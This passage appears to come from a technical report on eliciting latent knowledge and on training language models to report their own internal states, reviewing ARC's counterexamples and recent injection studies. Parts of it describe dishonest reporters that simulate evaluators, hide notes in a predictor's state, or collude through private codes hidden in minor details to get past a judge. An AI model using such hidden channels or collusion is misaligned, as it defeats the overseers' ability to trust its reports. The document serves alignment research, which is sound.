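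The designers could also train several reporters and have them check one another. One reporter changes the predictor's state, and another answers questions about the result without having learned the code that the first one uses. If the answers are wrong, at least one of the two is dishonest, and the designers penalise both. A direct translator would be penalised whenever its partner was dishonest, but it would still do better than the others on average.

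Suppose 10 of 100 reporters are direct translators and the other 90 use notes. Each direct translator passes only with the 9 other translators, or about 9% of its 99 possible partners. If each of the 90 has its own code, none of them passes with any partner. If the 90 share a code, each passes with the 89 others, or about 90% of its possible partners. The repair therefore assumes that the reporters' codes differ and that they can't work out one another's. Reporters trained in the same way on the same predictor might well arrive at the same code, and the joint penalty rewards them for doing so.

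ARC's more basic objection is that selecting reporters that agree with one another can help only if some of them are already direct translators, and that producing even one direct translator is most of the problem.

The last repair combines Demski's test with the proposal to compress the predictor's state. One reporter makes the requested change to the full state, and a second answers questions from the compressed version. A note about what the judge requested contains no information about the scene, so the compressor should discard it.

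But the judge sees only whether the final answers are right, so training has to reward or penalise the two reporters and the compressor together. All three do well if they find a way to pass the message on. They can hide it in details such as the minute at which a guard walks past or the angle of a chair. The compressor has to keep these details because they affect the answers to legitimate questions, and the judge has no expectations about them.

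ARC found the same weakness in a different family of proposals, which reward a reporter if its answers help another AI system with some task. The two systems could develop a private code and pass information through the wording of the answers. Restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent makes this harder, but the reporter could still encode information in answers about facts that nobody can check against other facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. This objection assumes that the reporter could do so efficiently, which ARC considers an additional pessimistic assumption, so it is less certain than the objections about fixed signals.

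Designers might instead train a separate model to detect hidden notes. This could fail for a reason ARC gives in reply to a related idea, training a model to recognise a human simulator from its internals. Any reporter has a more complicated version that does the same thing but that other models can't decipher. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, even the disguised simulator may be simpler than the direct translator.

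### What training would actually find

Like ARC's earlier counterexamples, these show only what is possible, not what gradient descent would produce. ARC does this deliberately. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a plausible, internally consistent case in which it fails. The case doesn't have to be likely, and one is enough to defeat the strategy.

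They give two reasons for this strictness. A method that works for AI systems at human level might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also think it may be faster to look for a method that always works, because they can test ideas on very simple imaginary predictors without waiting for experiments. A successful counterexample, like the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, removes a guarantee but doesn't establish how likely failure is. A developer who had to train a reporter today could still reasonably use Demski's test, since it makes dishonesty more complicated, even if not impossible.

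Estimating the probability requires knowing whether a search for interventions tends to find shortcuts, and whether ordinary networks contain any. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested both. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on any of the test prompts but could become active when someone altered the models' activations. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about, for example, a king. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to determine exactly which successful interventions depended on them.

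They used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in the activations to swap between two prompts so that the answer changes as intended. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their ordinary range, 81% to 100% of the search's successful interventions got most of their effect from the planted pathway. The search was trained only to produce the right answer, and it found the shortcut in every model. This supports the part of ARC's argument about the search.

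Checking whether the altered activations looked ordinary did not expose the shortcuts. On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest ordinary state had a worse-than-chance AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary states than those that did not.

A better check looks at later neurons. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified shortcuts well when the shortcuts pushed neurons outside that range, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions did better in most cases but were not reliable. A reporter's note could also consist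 of ordinary values in an unusual combination.

In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity later in the network reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the shortcut from nearly all to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions the model actually used for the task, the penalty no longer prevented false successes. Like the penalty, combining noise with a limit on changes works only when the search can find a genuine change.

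Ordinary networks seem to contain few such shortcuts. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their ordinary range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such activity when the search could not use the model's main directions. These figures may be too low, because the check could have missed shortcuts that use only ordinary values.

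These results are encouraging for networks that nobody has trained to contain a shortcut, but Demski's procedure trains the reporter while the search is running. A reporter is itself a neural network, and tiny, meaningless changes to a network's input can often flip its answer, so the search could find changes that act as a crude signal early in training. To keep passing when asked further questions, the reporter would also have to learn to treat these changes as descriptions of events. Liu and Chen worked with fixed models, so their experiments don't show whether a reporter would learn this during training.

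### Making any set of answers "true"

A more general objection applies even to a reporter that only translates and never simulates anyone. Training has to find a dictionary that connects human words with parts of the predictor. The only evidence about the dictionary is the answers that people have labelled, so training will favour any dictionary under which those answers are true. One such dictionary might connect "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs.

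Suppose a predictor has a million activations, each on in a random half of all scenes, and people have answered the same yes-or-no question about each of 15 scenes. An unrelated activation has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching all 15 answers, so about 30 will match by chance. With 40 scenes, almost certainly none will. But a reporter can also combine activations in complicated ways, and there are vastly more combinations than activations.

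Mathematical logic has an extreme version of this. A set of sentences is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns an object or relation to each word. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. Similarly, a reporter could learn to give the answers people expect and construct a dictionary under which the predictor's state makes them true. It would then be "translating" the predictor without conveying anything the predictor represents.

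Demski's requirement that changes on both sides match was meant to exclude arbitrary pairings, like the one between a wall clock and a computer program. It may not be enough, because two systems can have the same pattern of causes and effects and still be about different things. For example, a simple model of the solar system without its labels could pass for a model of an atom.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about interventions. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by mapping its activations to the algorithm's variables, using the map to change a variable, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always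 produce different activations.

Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which can't do any task, and mapped their internals to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence that mentions two people. With a sufficiently powerful map, the interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time. Requiring the map to be linear avoids this problem, but networks may represent some facts in non-linear ways, and there is no principled rule for how complicated a map may be. As a model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so a simple map that works is better evidence than a complicated one. In Demski's test, matching consequences are therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the designers also limit the reporter's complexity.

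The designers could instead train the reporter on mechanistic interpretability, the work of finding out how a network computes its outputs. They would show the reporter a part of the predictor, ask what it represents, and grade the answer against what an expert concluded after examining the same part with all available tools. They would start with small parts and move up to larger ones, in the hope that the reporter would learn the experts' methods and apply them where no expert had looked. Unlike a label such as "the diamond is safe", which depends only on the scene, the experts' labels depend on the predictor's structure. Like Demski's test, this approach concerns what the predictor represents, whether or not it is true.

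The reporter could also learn from the predictor's history. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others passed it on. Similarly, if the designers know that the predictor is about to train on pictures of cats, they can watch for the part that begins to respond to cats and keep track of it as the predictor changes. They hope to understand the predictor completely while it is still simple and to maintain that understanding as it becomes more complex.

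ARC's objection to the similar plan of training a sequence of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors applies here too. A predictor may at some point develop an entirely new way of predicting, alongside the old one, that has little influence at first. A direct translator would then need a new part to translate it. If simulating people is easier than learning that part, training may produce a reporter that translates the old way of predicting and simulates people for the new one.

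Training on experts' labels also has the weakness of training on any labels, because a reporter that outputs what an expert would conclude scores at least as well as one that outputs what the predictor represents. The two reporters give different answers about the parts of the network that experts would misread. Experts are less necessary if good interpretations are always simple, since penalising complexity should then make it easy to favour direct translators. But if good interpretations are complicated, experts will find it hard to tell whether they have discovered a structure or invented it.

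The approach also requires experts who can do the job. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argues that there is no plausible account of how the field would solve problems like eliciting latent knowledge. The essay dates from around the first results with dictionary learning, a way of splitting activations into separate features, and its main evidence is that interpretability work at the time left much of models' performance unexplained. It still considers the field a reasonable bet.

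ARC later moved to an approach that needs explanations of the predictor but no dictionary. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the aim is to explain a regularity in the predictor's output, such as a diamond that keeps appearing from one frame to the next, in terms of the network's weights and the kind of input it receives. In a simple predictor, the explanation might be that it treats objects as permanent. In one that models physics in detail, the explanation might involve light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor forecasts more footage of the diamond, the designers would check whether the usual explanation still accounts for it. If the diamond appears because of a thief's screen, the usual explanation fails, and they can reject the plan without knowing which activations stand for a diamond.

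## Training on internal states that the experimenter has set

In Demski's test, the search for a change to the predictor's state relies on the reporter's own answers, so a dishonest reporter can lead the search to a change that suits it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models on interventions they had chosen themselves, so they knew what a correct report would say and could grade the model's report without trusting it. So far they have asked about much simpler things than whether a diamond is missing.

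### Two kinds of label

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector that represents bread to a model's activations and asks whether the model detects an unusual thought. The prompt is the same as in trials without a vector, so it doesn't reveal the answer. The experimenter knows the answer because they added the vector. The correct report, "bread", is a content label, which records what the experimenter put into the state.

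An effect label records how the network's output changed after the experimenter altered its internal state, for example "the answer changes from Italy to France". The experimenter gets the label by comparing the new output with the original.

Content labels require the experimenter to know what the vector represents. If a vector thought to represent bread actually represents food in general, the experimenter will mark an accurate report of "food" as wrong. The experimenter can produce effect labels without this knowledge, by patching any group of activations and observing the result, but these labels don't identify what the activations represent.

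Labels that describe a patch's effect can go out of date during training, because the model's weights change and it may respond differently to the same patch. A label that records which vector the experimenter added remains true, although the vector may gradually stop representing the same concept.

Content labels rule out one simple kind of evaluation simulator, a reporter that outputs what a reader of the prompt would believe. The text is the same with and without the vector, so this reporter can do no better than chance.

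### Claude's reports of injected concepts

The training studies build on 2025 experiments in which Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested models' reports without training the models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't establish whether a model is examining its own state, because models have learned from text how people describe their thoughts.

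For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" the word, and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a word's vector to the activations while the model processed the question and responded. A response counted as a success if the model said there was an injected thought before naming it, and named it correctly.

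Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. A model would be very unlikely to name the right word by luck, so even 20% is good evidence that the vector influenced the reports. But Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have made up the other details they gave about the experience.

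Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Random vectors were less effective, and the model noticed only 9 out of 100 even at a high strength. When the prompt asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it recognised the injection.

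Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through words the model has already produced. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just being inclined to say a word. If a vector for love makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the statement may be true, but the model may have had no representation of its own thought until it finished the sentence. Asking the model whether there is an unexpected thought adds a step between the vector and the answer. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence, not proof, that the fourth condition is met.

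In another experiment, which did not mention injected thoughts, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations from before the forced answer, the model more often said that it had meant to. Adding it to later activations had no similar effect. The model had never chosen the word, so its claim to have meant it was false, but the claim fit the state that Lindsey had set.

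### Predicting what a patch will do

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on effect labels. They used two copies of a model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They froze one copy, the target, and trained the other, the explainer, to predict the effects of patching the target. Freezing the target keeps the labels correct, but the explainer therefore learns to describe the model as it was before this training.

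The patches came from pairs of sentences about facts, such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". Each prompt ended with the same list of possible answers. The researchers ran the target on the Rome sentence but replaced its activations at one word, in one of four blocks of layers, with the average of the corresponding activations from the Paris sentence. They recorded whether the target's answer changed and what it became.

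The explainer received the sentence about Rome, the location of the patch and the vector that the researchers had patched in, which they inserted into its prompt as if it were a word. It had to state whether the answer would change and what the answer would be. The loss is

L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

where q is the question about the patch, T(M, q) is the outcome that the researchers observed in the target M, and p is the probability that the explainer gives to a correct description of that outcome. These are the shares of predictions that were exactly right:

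| Explainer | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| The same, trained without the patched-in vector | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| The other of the two models, trained | 54.1% | 41.7% |
| Untrained copy of the target | 5.0% | 3.2% |

Training made a large difference, and each model predicted its own earlier version better than the other model did. Li, Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. Llama does better than Qwen when Llama is the target, so Qwen isn't simply the better explainer.

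In the second row, however, removing the vector lowered the explainers' scores by only about four points, and they still beat the other model, which had the vector. Much of a copy's advantage may therefore come from predicting how the target normally answers. When a patch has no effect, the correct description includes the target's original answer, which a copy can predict from the text.

The location of a patch can also reveal its effect. The researchers balanced their data to reduce this problem, but some regularities remained. In at least three of the four blocks of layers in Llama's training data, patching at the listed answer that belonged to the other sentence always changed the output. An explainer could learn to predict a change to "France" whenever the patch was at the word "France", without using the patched-in vector.

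Li, Guo and colleagues also tried labels that record the effect of changing the input. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and trained a copy of the model to predict how the answer would change without the hint. The trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama and 8.9% for an untrained Qwen. The hint affected the answer in roughly half of the examples, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. Training on altered inputs can correct false accounts of what influenced an answer if the influence is in the text, where the experimenter can remove it.

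### Training a model to detect a vector

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, to report injected concepts. They made vectors for 500 concepts in much the same way as Lindsey, and added them at the end of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They then fine-tuned the model to give the correct response, such as "I detect an injected thought about" the concept, or a statement that there was none. In this report's notation, the loss is in effect

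L = −log p(r | x, h\*)

where x is the prompt, h\* is the altered state and r is the correct response.

In half of the 6,828 examples, the researchers injected a concept vector and the model had to name the concept. In another quarter, they injected a concept vector but the prompt suggested a different concept. An eighth had no injection, and the last eighth had a random vector of the same length as a concept vector, for which the correct response was that there was no injected thought. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary instructions and responses to preserve the models' other abilities.

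They tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the seven models reported a thought when there was no injection. Gemma 2 9B detected fewer injections (90.8%) but named more of the concepts (78.2%), while Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%.

Further tests show that Gemma could usually tell an injected concept from a random vector or a concept suggested by the prompt. It correctly rejected 94% of random vectors. When the prompt claimed that the researchers were injecting one concept but they injected another, Gemma named the injected concept 89% of the time. This fell to 70% when the system prompt named the wrong concept as the one Gemma was discussing.

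Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain why a network should be able to learn this. Suppose the activations that a prompt normally produces vary around an average μ, and the matrix Σ describes how they vary. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best way to detect a known vector v is to compute

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h\* − μ)

and report an injection if s is large enough. This measures how far the state has moved in the direction of v, giving less weight to directions in which it often moves anyway. How well the detector separates altered states from ordinary ones depends on

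α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This theory predicts that detection will rise sharply once the strength α is large enough. In Gemma, it rose from near zero at a strength of 0.5 to over 90% at 2. The theory also predicts that a detector for one direction will miss a vector of the same length in another direction. The researchers tested this by calculating concept vectors with other methods and scaling them to the same length. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of the vectors whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more (1 means the same direction), and at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3.

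The model had therefore learned to recognise a family of directions, not altered states in general. This family included directions for many concepts absent from training, but the model might not report a natural state that represents one of these concepts in a different direction.

The training also damaged the models. Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though using the adapter at 90% strength raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before, even without steering. The trained models also did not resist the injections they could report. When the researchers used vectors to push Gemma towards specific wrong answers, it gave them 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1% before training. The increase is partly because the original models more often responded to strong steering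 with gibberish.

### Locating the altered sentence

A yes-or-no question can mislead if an injected vector makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this problem in a small Llama model and switched to asking where the injection was. They showed the model ten neutral sentences and added a concept vector to its activations at the words of one of them. The beginning of the response, which they wrote themselves, stated that there was an injected thought, and the model had to supply the number i of the sentence. The loss is

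L = −log p(i | x, h\*)

where x is the prompt, including the start of the response. The text contains no clue to the number, because the researchers chose the sentence at random.

They varied the layer and the strength of the injection during training, and tested the models on 50 new concepts. The table shows the average accuracy across all the layers and strengths they tested, together with results on a second task that was not part of the training:

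| Model | Locating the sentence: before | After | Comparing strengths: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The smallest model improved the most, from 15.4% to 100% accuracy at its best layer and injection strength. The larger models already located every injection at their best settings before training, so training mainly increased the range of settings at which they could do the task.

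Training on random vectors raised the 1B model's average only to 14.9%, much less than training on concept vectors did. In this study, the correct response to a random vector was the number of the sentence that contained it, whereas Fonseca Rivera and Africa taught their models to report that a random vector was not a thought. The two studies therefore gave opposite labels to much the same kind of state. Even when experimenters know what they did to a network, they still have to decide which description of the resulting state counts as correct.

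In the second task, the researchers added the same vector to two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which had the stronger injection. The 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% after a version of the training that also taught it to name the concept. Hahami and colleagues claim, based on this rise, that the training generalised to the task, but guessing would score 50%. Before training, the model chose the weaker injection about 70% of the time, so it was already sensitive to strength. Training removed this tendency without making the model reliably choose the stronger injection.

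The trained 1B model reached 100% at its best setting for this task, but its average was only 52.2%, so it must have done no better than guessing across the other settings taken together. The 3B and 8B models had also reached 100% at their best settings before training. These results are weak evidence that the models learned a general way of reading their own activations.

### Learning a new ability or revealing an old one

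Larger models may need much less training because they can already do part of the task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) kept the weights of Google's Gemma 3 27B fixed and trained a single vector that was added to the model's activations on every input. The training data covered 400 concepts, and half the examples had no injection. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate at which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points. There were still no false positives.

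A single constant vector can encode little about a new method of detecting thoughts, so the researchers conclude that it mainly makes the model more likely to report what it can already detect. As further evidence, removing the direction associated with refusing requests also raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Companies' later training may have taught models to deny having thoughts.

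Models not trained for the task can also locate injections. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at one of ten marked words and let the model choose a word or answer "none". Three open models with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters chose the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the words. These figures are for concepts, layers and strengths that had worked well in earlier tests. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below chance.

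A model can also report on an intervention that has already ended. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers added a vector only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model about it. The answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the vector represented, about half of the maximum. The researchers call this "intervention reporting", a modest term that also suits the other injection studies.

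### An active concept is not a belief

Injecting a diamond vector into a model activates the concept of a diamond. The same concept may be active when a predictor represents the diamond as safe, when it represents the diamond as stolen, and when it processes a question about diamonds. "Diamond" is a correct content label in all three cases, but the owner of the vault needs a reporter that can tell whether the predictor represents the diamond as safe or as stolen.

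*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests that a belief also lasts from one situation to another and affects what the model does in them. The researchers fine-tuned models on how a person with a certain belief reacts in conversations with a counsellor. The models then favoured that belief on a questionnaire even without the counselling prompt, although the effect was smaller. The belief also influenced their choices in unrelated tasks. Stating the belief in the prompt, instead of training the model on reactions, had the same effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

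Steering also affects behaviour, as when Fonseca Rivera and Africa pushed models towards wrong answers. But if adding a vector for London makes a model call London the capital of France, the vector may only have made the model more likely to say "London". To show that the model had come to believe the claim, an experimenter would also want it to draw the consequences, for example by saying that the French parliament is in London.

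Effect labels have a different limitation. Suppose a thief has put up the screen, and the experimenter changes the predictor's diamond variable from "present" to "missing". The predicted footage still shows the diamond, so the correct effect label is "no change". An explainer could predict that label perfectly without ever reporting whether the diamond is there. Questions about the effects of other changes might reveal how the predictor's variables are connected, but even a full account of the connections would not include each variable's current value.

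Content labels could in principle describe beliefs. The experimenter could patch the part of the predictor's state that represents an empty pedestal from a scene of open theft into a scene in which the diamond is safe, and train the reporter to say that the diamond is gone. None of the three training studies used such labels. Their vectors stand for single concepts, and their patches come with questions about the network's next answer. The experimenter would first have to show that the patched part represents the theft and that later parts of the predictor use it as a representation of the theft.

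### From artificial states to natural ones

Training on injected states can improve reports of natural ones only if the two resemble each other. Lindsey found some evidence that they do by telling models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while copying out an unrelated sentence. The models' activations moved towards the vector for that word, and more so than when they were told not to think about it. The vector therefore captures something that the model also produces without an injection.

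A network can also hold information where it affects the network's behaviour but not its reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices according to the random preferences of 100 fictional characters. Early in training, the model mostly made the right choices but did not report the preferences faithfully. Later, its choices were only modestly better, but the faithfulness of its reports had reached 0.83 without any training on reporting. When the researchers removed the trained adapter one layer at a time, the later version of the model responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the earlier version did. They suggest that the preferences had to move to the right place in the network before the model could report them.

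When Hahami and colleagues always injected at the same layer, the 1B model's accuracy across layers reached only 28.2%, less than half its accuracy with random layers. Varying where a concept is injected may therefore matter as much as varying the concept.

A more basic obstacle is that an injected concept doesn't fit its context. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detecting an injection requires the model to recognise whether its internal state fits the rest of the context. A predictor's belief that a thief has taken the diamond does fit, because the predictor inferred it from the footage, so a model that had learned to report only what didn't fit would not report the theft. Training a model to name the concept might transfer better than training it to notice the injection, since naming depends on what the state represents. Even then, the model could learn to decode the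 experimenter's vectors and continue to simulate an evaluator whenever no vector was injected, like the reporter that reads a note in the predictor's state.

The most encouraging evidence comes from changing a network's weights instead of its activations. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random preference weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and had a weight for ceiling height. The training data contained the characters' choices but not their preference weights. The researchers then asked the models to report the weights they were using, and compared these reports with weights estimated from the models' further choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. After training on correct reports for half of the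 characters, it was 0.74 and 0.75 for the other half.

Plunkett and colleagues then asked about 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models. Training on reports about the artificial preferences raised the correlation for these natural ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. A reporter for the vault would need this kind of transfer. But the questions about natural preferences had the same form as those about artificial ones, and the researchers do not claim that the models examined their own internals. The models may have become better at working out what a character would want and expressing it on the required scale.

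Results in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) are less encouraging. Fine-tuning barely improved how well Llama and Qwen described their own general dispositions, with scores rising from 0.18 to 0.19 in Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 in Qwen. In another experiment, models became much better at predicting how readily they would agree with statements, but the fine-tuning had also changed how readily they agreed. The paper recommends comparing a trained model's reports with its new behaviour, not with the behaviour that supplied the training labels. Li, Guo and colleagues avoid this problem only by asking about a frozen copy.

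Training on more varied states might help. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) made many copies of a model and trained a different known behaviour into each, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. It then trained one shared adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour, and tested the adapter on copies it had not been trained on. Such an adapter has to work on many networks with different weights, and it reports lasting dispositions instead of single concepts, although the experimenters still deliberately trained in each disposition.

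Designers could test the transfer to natural beliefs directly by training a reporter only on states they had set, then asking it about facts that the predictor had inferred for itself and that people could check. For example, a reporter trained on thefts patched into the predictor's state could be asked about real thefts that people can see. Success would show that the reporter can answer correctly without the experimenter's intervention. But the predictor might represent visible thefts differently from those too subtle for any person to detect, in which case the reporter may never have learned to read the part of the predictor's state that represents the subtle ones.

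## Whether the trained reports depend on the state they describe

Researchers who set a model's internal state can check whether its report of that state is correct. But a correct report may not depend on the state, because the intervention could have produced the report by another route. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named this problem causal bypassing, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises their 2025 argument.

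### Two routes to a correct report

If a report depends on the state, the causes form a chain:

intervention → state → report

With causal bypassing, the intervention causes both the state and the report:

state ← intervention → report

No arrow runs from the state to the report in the second diagram, yet the report is correct after every intervention.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to choose flats with high ceilings. The training gives ceiling height a weight of 80 in the model's choices, and also leaves the model with a stored description of itself as caring about ceilings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that stored knowledge of this kind could explain the accurate reports in the preference experiments by Plunkett and colleagues. If an experimenter then sets the weight to −50 without touching the description, the two kinds of report come apart:

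| | Weight used in choices | Report that depends on the weight | Report from the stored description |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Weight then set to −50 | −50 | −50 | 80 |

A good test therefore needs an intervention that changes the state and could plausibly produce a correct report only through that state. The two parts of Lindsey's injection test, detecting an injected thought and naming it, meet this standard to different degrees. A vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of having been tampered with, so Morris and Plunkett regarded a "yes" to the detection question as the strongest evidence available against bypassing. Naming the thought is much weaker evidence, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway.

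This is a problem for the vault, because "someone has altered my state" is a report about the intervention and the owner wants a report about the diamond. The reporter that reads a note left in the predictor's state also answers correctly after every intervention, but it simulates a person when nobody has intervened. It has to learn a code to read the note. In injection experiments, there may be a second way to answer correctly after interventions that needs no code, because adding a vector is a crude change to the state and has many effects at once.

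Researchers also need to check that the intervention produces the intended state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a task in which a model, trained with supervision of its intermediate steps, kept track of a changing value. Editing the stored value made the model apply the next operation to the edited value, so the edit had set the state. With ordinary steering, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and steering by a natural amount had little effect. A vector for theft might therefore make a model talk about theft without putting it in the state it would have been in if it had inferred that a theft had occurred.

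### Saying "yes" to everything

A general drift towards "yes" was the reason Hahami and colleagues gave up yes-or-no questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, before any training on reports, they measured how far an injection moved the model's preference for "yes" over "no":

Δ = (z_yes − z_no) with the injection − (z_yes − z_no) without it

Here z is a logit, the score a model gives a word before converting its scores to probabilities. Δ was computed for a question about an injected thought and for questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?", at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was indistinguishable from zero. The model became more likely to report a thought only because it became more likely to answer "yes" in general.

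Lindsey's control questions on Claude showed no rise in "yes" answers, but counting answers can hide a bias. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = z_yes − z_no

Raising d by 4 increases this probability from 0.005% to 0.25% if d starts at −10, and from 5% to 73% if it starts at −3. The same increase would leave the answer about the Moon unchanged but flip the answer to a question the model was less sure about. Lindsey's control rules out a bias strong enough to overturn obvious facts, but a weaker one could still affect the answer to a question as strange as whether somebody has injected a thought.

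*Latent Introspection* shows how much the choice of control questions matters. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, injections moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. They moved it by up to 8 points on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift, 39.1 points, was on the question about injection, but in several conditions the probability moved more on the questions that people often get wrong.

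The bias can also be specific to the experiment's own wording. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected concepts into the much larger Qwen3-235B and asked it questions that closely resembled the real one. At one setting, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. At many layers, it said that another model had received an injection as often as it said that it had received one itself. At other layers, it reported its own injection more often than it made any of these false claims, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case for real detection on those layers.

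Asking where the injection is avoids this bias, but such a test still needs trials without an injection. On those trials, the three models tested by Zou and colleagues correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time on average. With one way of labelling the positions, Llama did so only 13% of the time and usually named a position where nothing had been injected.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers a different kind of evidence against a simple bias. If a model said "yes" whenever the injected vector v pointed far enough along some "yes" direction u, so that u·v > t for a positive threshold t, then v and −v could not both produce a "yes", because u·(−v) = −u·v. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. The model detected both injections for 23.3% of the pairs. A single "yes"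 direction can't account for these cases, though it may contribute to the effect.

Steering could also produce a "yes" less directly. A model pushed towards talking about bread might say that it detects a thought because this gives it an opening to mention bread. To test this, the researchers changed the prompt so that a model answering "no" could talk about any concept it liked. In another version, they told the model that it would lose its reward if it mentioned a concept. Both Gemma and Qwen3-235B still detected a moderate share of injections, with no false positives, so it is unlikely that they said "yes" only to get an opening to mention the concept.

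### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald accept that large models can detect injections, but argue that the models do not detect what the injection contains. They tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported up to 54% of injections but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the concept was, whereas partial access to the content should lead to related guesses, such as foods for "bread".

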